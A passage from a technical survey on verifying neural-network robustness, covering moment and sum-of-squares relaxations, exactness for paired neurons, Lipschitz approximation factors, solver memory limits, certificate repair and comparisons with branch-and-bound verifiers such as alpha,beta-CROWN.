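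### Neurons that share inputs in pairs

The July 2026 paper by Azuma and colleagues extends exactness at order two to layers in which some neurons interact. The result applies to one hidden layer with a box of inputs and a linear objective. The undecided neurons, those that can switch within the box, are the nodes of the *input-sharing graph*. An edge joins two of them if some input has a nonzero weight in both.

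The theorem requires this graph to be a *matching*, meaning that each undecided neuron shares inputs with at most one other. The problem then splits into parts that share no variables, each a single neuron or a pair, and the sparse relaxation gives each part its own block.

Each pair also has to be *regular rank-one*, which combines two requirements:

- On the shared inputs, the two neurons' weight vectors are proportional, or one of them is zero. Both neurons then depend on the shared inputs only through a single number $t$.
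- Whatever the values of the shared inputs, the inputs that belong to one neuron alone can still switch it on and off.

After rescaling $t$ to $[-1, 1]$, the pre-activation of neuron $h$ is

$$z_h = p_h + \alpha_h t, \qquad A_h \le p_h \le B_h,$$

where $p_h$ collects the neuron's private inputs and its bias. The second requirement becomes $A_h + |\alpha_h| < 0 < B_h - |\alpha_h|$.

The objective must also satisfy a condition. Neurons that are always on add terms to it that are linear in the inputs, and within each pair these terms must depend on the inputs only through $p_1$, $p_2$ and $t$.

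### Why the pair needs no joint inequalities

The proof describes the convex hull of all the values a pair can take. For one neuron with output $x_h$, the hull of the possible values of $(z_h, x_h)$ is a triangle at each of the two ends, $t = -1$ and $t = 1$. Any point of the neuron's graph at an intermediate $t$ is a weighted average of a point from each end, with weights $(1-t)/2$ and $(1+t)/2$. The hull for all $t$ therefore consists of the weighted averages of a point from one triangle and a point from the other.

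Now suppose a point for the pair is such that each neuron's part, together with the common $t$, lies in that neuron's own hull. Each part is a mixture of an end point at $t = -1$ and an end point at $t = 1$, and both mixtures have the same weights because $t$ determines them. We can therefore combine the two neurons' end points at each of these values of $t$. The combinations are in the pair's hull because the neurons vary independently when $t$ is fixed. The pair's hull thus consists of the two one-neuron hulls joined by the shared $t$, and no inequality needs to involve both neurons.

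By Farkas' lemma, a linear bound on the pair is then a nonnegative combination of inequalities that each involve $t$ and one neuron. Each inequality has a certificate of order two, and adding these certificates with the same weights certifies the bound on the pair. Substituting the original inputs for $t$ and $p_h$ does not raise the degree.

The July 2026 paper takes its one-neuron certificates from the journal version of the earlier paper, which it cites for neurons with several inputs. The 2025 preprint proves its single-neuron theorem for one input only, so the new theorem depends on the extension to several inputs.

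The hull argument can fail when neurons lack private inputs. Let $x_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ and $x_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$, so that $x_1 - x_2 = t$. At $t = 0$, the separate hulls allow $x_1 = \tfrac12$ and $x_2 = 0$, which violates this equation.

### A network with four neurons

The paper's example has four inputs between $-1$ and 1 and the pre-activations

$$v_1 = \tfrac12u_1 + u_2, \qquad v_2 = -\tfrac12u_1 + u_3, \qquad v_3 = u_4, \qquad v_4 = u_2 + 2.$$

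The task is to maximise $x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3 + x_4$, where $x_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(v_j)$. The fourth neuron is always on, so $x_4 = u_2 + 2$, and the other three are undecided. Neurons 1 and 2 share $u_1$, and neuron 3 shares no input with either, so the graph is a matching with one edge. The shared part $\pm\tfrac12u_1$ varies by at most $\tfrac12$ in each direction and the private inputs $u_2$ and $u_3$ vary by 1, so the pair is regular. The term $u_2$ that $x_4$ adds to the objective is the private part of neuron 1, so the condition on the objective allows it.

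Neuron 3 contributes at most 0. For the pair, four inequalities are enough:

$$u_2 \le 1, \qquad x_1 \le 1 + \tfrac12u_1, \qquad x_2 \le 1 - \tfrac12u_1, \qquad -\tfrac12u_1 \le \tfrac12.$$

Adding the inequalities, with the third counted twice, gives $u_2 + x_1 + 2x_2 \le \tfrac92$. The fourth neuron adds a constant 2, so the upper bound is $\tfrac{13}{2}$, and the input $(-1, 1, 1, -1)$ attains it. As expected from the proof, none of the inequalities added involves both $x_1$ and $x_2$.

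The triangle relaxation gives 7 on this problem. The plain order-one relaxation, with the box in quadratic form, gives about 6.51. At order two, Azuma and colleagues computed a certificate for the pair at the exact value, with an error of at most $1.5\cdot10^{-8}$ in any coefficient.

### The distance to a fully connected layer

In a fully connected layer, all undecided neurons share the same inputs. With three undecided neurons, the graph contains a triangle and so is not a matching. Two undecided neurons also violate the theorem's conditions, because neither has a private input that could switch it once the shared inputs are fixed. The theorem therefore covers a fully connected layer only if at most one neuron is undecided. The 500-neuron digit networks of Raghunathan and colleagues had about a hundred or more undecided neurons on a typical image.

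The theorem does not cover even the two-neuron network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, because the weight vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are not proportional. Its conditions suit layers whose neurons mostly take separate inputs, such as a convolution with a single filter and non-overlapping windows. Azuma and colleagues leave open longer chains and trees of neurons, cycles, and pairs that share more than one direction.

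### A guaranteed factor for the Lipschitz problem

The factor of 1.783 that Wang and colleagues guarantee for the SDP bound on the free-slope Lipschitz problem with one hidden layer comes from an inequality that Alexander Grothendieck proved in 1956. Let $M = A_1^\top\mathrm{diag}(c)$, so that the objective is $t^\top M u$ with the entries of $t$ in $[-1, 1]$ and the slopes $u$ in $[0, 1]$. The maximum is at a corner, where every $t_i$ is $1$ or $-1$ and every slope is 0 or 1. Writing $u = \tfrac12(\mathbf 1 + s)$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the all-ones vector, turns the slopes into signs too:

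$$t^\top M u = \tfrac12\bigl(t^\top M s + t^\top M\mathbf 1\bigr).$$

Multiplying the last term by an extra sign $s_0$ makes the whole expression a sum of products of one $t_i$ and one $s_j$. This does not change the maximum, because if $s_0 = -1$, one can reverse all the signs without changing the value. If $N$ is the matrix $M$ extended by the column $M\mathbf 1$, the problem is to maximise $\tfrac12\sum_{ij} N_{ij}t_is_j$ over the signs $t_i$ and $s_j$.

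The SDP replaces each sign by a unit vector and each product by a dot product. Grothendieck's inequality limits what this can add:

$$\max_{\text{unit vectors}} \sum_{ij} N_{ij}\,\vec t_i\cdot\vec s_j \ \le\ K_G\, \max_{\text{signs}} \sum_{ij} N_{ij}\,t_is_j.$$

The constant $K_G$ is the same for matrices of every size. Its exact value is unknown, but it is less than 1.783, so the SDP bound is less than 1.783 times the exact free-slope maximum for layers of any width. An image's certified radius is inversely proportional to the Lipschitz bound, so the SDP certifies at least 56% of the radius that the exact maximum would.

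The worst-case factor cannot be much smaller. On the four-neuron network that needed LiPopt-3, the SDP gives 2.83 instead of 2, a factor of 1.41. Wang and colleagues also cite a theorem by Raghavendra and Steurer that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better factor than $K_G$ for the sign problem if P ≠ NP and the *unique games conjecture*, an unproved assumption about the hardness of approximation, is true. The same limit applies to the Lipschitz problem, because a network with pairs of neurons with opposite output weights can encode any sign problem. Moment relaxations of a fixed order run in polynomial time, so under these assumptions order two or three could improve the bound on many networks but not the worst-case factor.

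The factor depends on the distance measure. For Euclidean distance, Wang and colleagues obtain $\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.25$ with a similar SDP, and show that LipSDP is the dual of that SDP for networks with one hidden layer. They warn that the problem can be much harder to approximate for $\ell_p$ distances with $p$ below 2.

Their SDP for deeper networks has no such factor. On an MNIST network with seven hidden layers of 64 neurons, it gave a bound of 8,327, while the steepest gradient among 200,000 sampled inputs was 1,131.

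## What limits the size of network that can be verified

The exactness theorems cover few trained networks, so in practice a verifier depends on the tightest bound its solver can compute. The table shows the network sizes each method reached. Unless noted otherwise, the networks are fully connected, and dashes separate the number of inputs and the number of neurons in each hidden layer.

| Method | Problem and activation | Certificate and order | Sparsity | Largest network reported | Hardware and time | What stopped it |
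|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | Margin; ReLU | SDP, order 1 | None | 784–500 | Four cores; 25 min per image | Solver memory and time |
| Batten and colleagues | Margin; ReLU | SDP, order 1 | Adjacent layers | Deep MNIST network, layers of 200 | 64 cores, 264 GB; 15 min per image | Number of classes: 20 h for one CIFAR-100 image |
| Boyer and colleagues | Margin, all classes at once; ReLU | SDP, order 1 | Adjacent layers | CIFAR-100 network | 64 cores, 264 GB; 35 min per image | Solver time |
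| Dathathri and colleagues | Margin; ReLU | Dual of the order-1 SDP | None; matrix never stored | Convolutional, over 10,000 activations | One graphics processor; up to 3 h per run | Loose bounds |
| Latorre and colleagues, LiPopt | Lipschitz; ReLU and smooth | LP, degree 2 to 4 | Cliques from the connections | 784–300–100 with 95% of weights pruned; 784–256 at degree 2 | 45 min for the second | Number of products |
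| Chen and colleagues, HR-2 | Lipschitz; ReLU | SDP, order 1, with order 2 on pairs | Pairs of variables | 784–500 | Laptop, 8 GB; 3.4 h per constant | Cubic terms from a second hidden layer |
| Newton and Papachristodoulou | Output range; ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | SOS, order 2 | Adjacent layers, missing monomials | Eight layers of 8 neurons | Four cores, 16 GB; 11 min for five layers | Width |
| Chen and colleagues, equilibrium networks | Margin; ReLU | SDP, order 1 | None | 784 inputs, 87 neurons | Laptop, 32 GB; 22 min per image | Solver limit of about 5,000 rows |
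| Yang and colleagues | Margin; sign | SDP, order 1, with extra constraints | Small overlapping cliques | 3,072–5,000–800 | 6 to 20 min per certified image | Loose bounds and a one-hour limit |

### Degree, width, inputs and classes

Polynomial degree limits the size of network that can be verified only in the Lipschitz problem, and only if the relaxation includes a moment for every path through the network. In the margin problem, extra layers only add blocks to the relaxation, and the width of the layers determines the size of each block.

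The inputs also form a layer, often the widest one. The largest classifier in the 2026 verification competition, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters and takes photographs with 150,528 input values. An order-one matrix over the inputs alone would take 181 GB. However, only inputs that can change need a variable. Ladner and colleagues list VGG-16 properties in which a single pixel changes, and image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. For such problems, the hidden layers are the main difficulty.

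The margin problem requires a separate program for each wrong class, so verification takes longer when there are more classes. The layer-wise SDP took 80 times as long for a CIFAR-100 image as for an image on the MNIST network with layers of 200, because there were 11 times as many programs and each took about seven times as long to solve. The number of programs grows only linearly with the number of classes, although Boyer and colleagues describe the growth as exponential. To isolate the effect of the number of classes, they merged three sets of small greyscale images into one with 67 classes and trained networks on 5, 20, 50 and 67 of them. The class-by-class method's running time rose steeply as classes were added, while that of their combined program stayed stable.

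Removing neurons that are always active more than halved the time the layer-wise SDP with cuts took on the smaller MNIST network. This loosened the bounds, but less so when more of the neurons were stable.

Lipschitz constants avoid the cost per image, because one constant per pair of classes can serve a whole test set.

### What the solver has to store

An interior-point method needs more memory than the size of the moment matrix suggests. At each step it solves a linear system with one equation per linear constraint of the SDP, which requires storing and factoring the system's matrix.

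At order one, every product of two variables has its own entry in the moment matrix, so the only linear constraints are those of the network. A network with 784 pixels and 500 neurons has a few thousand. At order two, the same moment appears in several entries. For example, $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ is the product of $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$, and also of $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_4$. The solver can either impose equations that make these entries agree or work with the SOS certificate, which has one equation per monomial. Either way, the system has at least about as many equations as moments.

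For a clique of two layers with 25 neurons each, the order-two moment matrix has 1,326 rows and fits in 14 MB. But it contains 316,251 moments, and a full linear system of that size takes up 800 GB. With eight neurons per layer, the linear system takes up 188 MB. Term sparsity can reduce these figures by removing monomials. The agreement conditions probably also explain why HR-2's pair matrices slow the solver down so much while adding so few moments.

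First-order methods such as SDP-FO replace the linear system with many gradient steps that each take little computation. Low-rank methods write the moment matrix as $VV^\top$, where $V$ has one row per variable and only a few columns. For the network with 784 inputs and 500 neurons, a $V$ with ten columns has 12,850 entries, while the full moment matrix has 826,255 distinct entries. The product $VV^\top$ is always positive semidefinite, but the optimisation problem in $V$ is no longer convex.

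Researchers have tried low-rank solvers on order-one relaxations of neural networks. Chiu and colleagues used one that two of them had published in 2023. It took 0.3 hours per image on a small fully connected MNIST network but was too slow for the other eight networks in their comparison. They consider even the best SDP solvers impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons. Boyer and colleagues suggest a 2024 low-rank solver for GPUs as a promising way to speed up their program, but their experiments use an interior-point solver on CPUs.

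In *Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) keep the clique structure when a certified bound is part of a training loss. Their method differentiates the bound block by block without building the dense certificate. On relatively large problems, it needed 1.7 GiB of memory, versus 160 GiB for a dense formulation. However, this saving concerns training, and their experiments cover polynomials, control and robotics but not image classifiers.

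### From an approximate solution to a valid bound

A solver that stops early, or simply rounds, may report a bound that is false. The disc problem from earlier shows how. The minimum of $x_1x_2$ on the unit disc is $-\tfrac12$. Suppose a solver reports the lower bound $-0.499$, with the identity

$$x_1x_2 + 0.499 = \sigma_0 + 0.499\,(1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2), \qquad \sigma_0 = x_1x_2 + 0.499\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2).$$

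The coefficients match exactly, but $\sigma_0$ is not a sum of squares. Its matrix has an eigenvalue of $-0.001$, and $\sigma_0$ is negative at $(1,-1)$. A solver with a tolerance of $0.01$ would still accept it.

We can repair the certificate by adding $0.001\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ to $\sigma_0$, which then becomes $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2$. The added term is at most $0.001$ on the disc, so lowering the reported bound by $0.001$ makes it valid. The corrected bound is $-0.5$, which is the exact minimum in this example.

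SDP-FO repairs its bound on the margin in the same way, and the repair works for multipliers from any solver. If the smallest eigenvalue of the dual matrix is $-\delta$, adding $\delta$ to every diagonal entry raises the bound by $\tfrac12\delta N$, where $N$ is the number of rows. For $N = 1{,}285$, an eigenvalue of $-10^{-6}$ raises the bound by less than 0.001, but an eigenvalue of $-10^{-3}$ raises it by 0.64, which is enough to lose many certificates. The repaired bound is valid at every step, but a first-order solver still has to run long enough to make $\delta$ small.

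At order two, rounding errors in the coefficients of the SOS identity can also add up. If all variables lie between $-1$ and $1$ and each of 316,251 coefficients is off by $10^{-8}$, the bound has to be loosened by about 0.003.

Approximate moments prove nothing, so after running a low-rank solver one has to recover multipliers from its solution and apply the correction above.

### Bound propagation with branch-and-bound

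The strongest general-purpose verifiers do not store products of neurons. α,β-CROWN bounds the margin from above by working back from the output through the layers, replacing each undecided ReLU with a line. If the neuron's coefficient is positive, this is the upper line of the triangle relaxation; if it is negative, it is a line $\alpha s$ below the ReLU, where $s$ is the neuron's input and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The result is an upper bound on the margin that is linear in the inputs, so its maximum over a box follows from the signs of the coefficients. Gradient steps then improve the slopes $\alpha$. If the bound is still inconclusive, the verifier picks an undecided neuron and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, using multipliers $\beta$ to include each case's sign condition in the bound. This *branch-and-bound* search stops splitting a case once its bound is good enough,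 and a graphics processor handles many cases at once.

For the two-neuron network from the first example, the true margin at radius 0.45 is $-0.1$, but the triangle relaxation gives 0.35 and the order-one SDP gives 0.09, so neither certifies the input. Splitting on the neurons certifies it with linear bounds alone. When the first neuron is off, the linear bound is $-0.1$. When it is on, the bound is still 0.35, so the verifier splits that case on the second neuron and gets a bound of $-0.1$ in both resulting cases. The proof therefore needs three linear bounds, but on a large network the number of cases can double with every split.

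Cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that remove no actual run still in question, can shorten the search. Earlier versions of α,β-CROWN took them from a general integer-programming solver, which may not find any within the time limit on a large network. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, obtain them from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for all inputs that switch neurons 1 and 3 off. The rest of the search can then assume that at least one of them is on. With $a_i = 1$ for "on" and $a_i = 0$ for "off", this is the inequality

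$$a_1 + a_3 \ge 1.$$

In the relaxation, the $a_i$ can take any value between 0 and 1, so the cut can tighten the bound even in cases where neither neuron has been split yet. Zhou and colleagues strengthen a cut by checking whether the proof would have worked with fewer neurons. They also search many shallow trees beforehand to collect more cuts. Their method runs on the competition's CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, which have between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters and were too large for the earlier cuts.

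In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of 3,373 instances, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues also report that SuperSimple, an entry that combines a PGD attack with bound propagation but never splits, proved only 544 properties, which gives an idea of how much splitting contributes. None of the 13 tool descriptions mentions a semidefinite or moment relaxation.

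The two CIFAR-100 networks have 17 and 19 convolutional layers. α,β-CROWN decided 160 of their 200 instances with a limit of 100 seconds each, even though the benchmark excludes images that simple bound propagation can certify. For comparison, the combined SDP of Boyer and colleagues took 35 minutes per image on a fully connected CIFAR-100 network.

Branch-and-bound also has limits. On a benchmark with six convolutional networks trained for certifiability, α,β-CROWN decided 38 of 60 instances. In an earlier run on 10,000 images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds, it timed out on 5% of images overall and on 14% for the hardest network.

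### Part of the SDP inside bound propagation

Bound propagation is much weaker when the allowed inputs form a Euclidean ball, because it encloses the ball in a box. In $n$ dimensions, the box's corners are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Chiu and colleagues' SDP-CROWN corrects for this without solving an SDP.

Consider $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ on the unit disc. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \tfrac12x + \tfrac12|x|$, the sum equals

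$$\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2) + \tfrac12\bigl(|x_1| + |x_2|\bigr).$$

Bound propagation takes the second part to be as large as 1, its maximum on the box around the disc. The second part is at most $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} \approx 0.71$ on the disc itself, because the two inputs cannot both be large. Using this smaller value lowers the upper bound on the sum from 1.71 to 1.41, which is the true maximum. With $n$ neurons and a ball around the origin, the constant in the linear bound can shrink by a factor of up to $\sqrt n$.

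For a ball of radius $\rho$ around any centre $\hat x$, Chiu and colleagues prove that

$$c^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \ \ge\ g^\top x - \tfrac12\Bigl(\lambda\,(\rho^2 - \|\hat x\|^2) + \tfrac1\lambda\,\|\phi\|^2\Bigr)$$

for every vector $g$ and every $\lambda > 0$. Here $\phi_i$ is the smallest of the three numbers $0$, $w_i$ and $c_i - w_i$, where $w = g + \lambda\hat x$. The slopes $g$ come from ordinary bound propagation, so the method adds only one parameter, $\lambda$, per layer. The inequality comes from the dual of a small SDP with a 3 × 3 matrix for each neuron and one constraint on the sum of all the squares. Products of different neurons do not appear, so SDP-CROWN keeps only part of the coupling in the full moment matrix. Its bound also needs no eigenvalue correction, because it holds for every $\lambda$ that gradient steps might produce.

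The table shows the share of 200 test images that each method certified and the time per image. The full SDP results come from the low-rank solver described above, and the fifth column shows branch-and-bound with cuts from an integer-programming solver. The last column uses the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, and its time is the total for computing that product.

| Network | Withstood PGD | Full SDP | SDP-CROWN | Branch-and-bound with cuts | Product of layer constants |
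|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, fully connected | 54% | 53%; 0.3 h | 32.5%; 2.5 s | 41%; 173 s | 29%; 0.02 s |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 84.5% | too slow | 81.5%; 12 s | 19.5%; 248 s | 77.5%; 0.1 s |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 72.5% | too slow | 63.5%; 73 s | 6%; 286 s | 47.5%; 1.2 s |

The largest network has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. Chiu and colleagues had retrained all the networks to have small Lipschitz constants, which helps explain why even a crude bound, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, beats branch-and-bound on the convolutional networks. The results cover only Euclidean balls, and bound propagation does not have this weakness on boxes, which most competition benchmarks use.

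### Two judgements on higher orders

Higher-order moment relaxations arguably take too much computation to compete with α,β-CROWN. An order-two relaxation of a network with five layers of eight neurons takes 11 minutes, while α,β-CROWN handles residual networks with millions of parameters. Its search can also keep improving a bound that is too loose, whereas a relaxation of fixed order gives only one value. The competition's aircraft collision-avoidance networks are small, with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, but an order-two relaxation would still need about 4.6 million moments per clique, and α,β-CROWN decided all 186 of their instances.

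The other view is that moment relaxations are most useful where faster methods give loose bounds. On the fully connected MNIST network in the last table, the full SDP certified 53% of the images, and PGD attacks showed that at most 54% could be robust, so the true share is known to within one percentage point. Without the SDP, the best certificate would be 41%, and it would be unclear whether the 13% between the two bounds were vulnerable or the verifiers were too weak. This makes the SDP useful as a reference even if it is too slow for routine use. The order-two bounds of Newton and Papachristodoulou can serve the same purpose for small networks. On binary networks, the SDP certified some images on which an exact solver ran out of time.

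The two approaches can also be combined. Boyer and colleagues already use α,β-CROWN to compute the activation bounds for their SDP. They suggest running the SDP inside a branch-and-bound search, where each split fixes a neuron, so the next program can be smaller. A tighter bound would leave fewer cases to examine, but the search would be faster overall only if this saved more time than the SDP's much longer solves added.

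The published comparisons do not show how often that would happen. Reported times for the order-one SDP on a 500-neuron MNIST network range from 25 to 329 minutes per image. Maleki and colleagues compared their SOCP with α,β-CROWN under a limit of 120 seconds per property, on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory, half as much as the card α,β-CROWN used in the competition. At radius 0.15, α,β-CROWN ran out of memory, while the SOCP finished. A card with more memory might have changed that result. Yang and colleagues compared their SDP for binary networks with an integer-programming solver, although the competition has a benchmark of binary traffic-sign classifiers.

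A fairer test could use the competition's sentence classifiers, which have 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Their order-one matrix has only 159 rows. At order two, each clique would contain the 30 inputs and one neuron, giving up to 128 blocks of side 528. The blocks share 46,376 moments, and a full linear system for those alone would take 17 GB, which is manageable for a server. α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 of the benchmark's instances within 20 seconds each, 418 of them with a proof. Running both relaxations on those 418 would show how many order one fails to prove, how many of these order two proves, and how long each relaxation takes.
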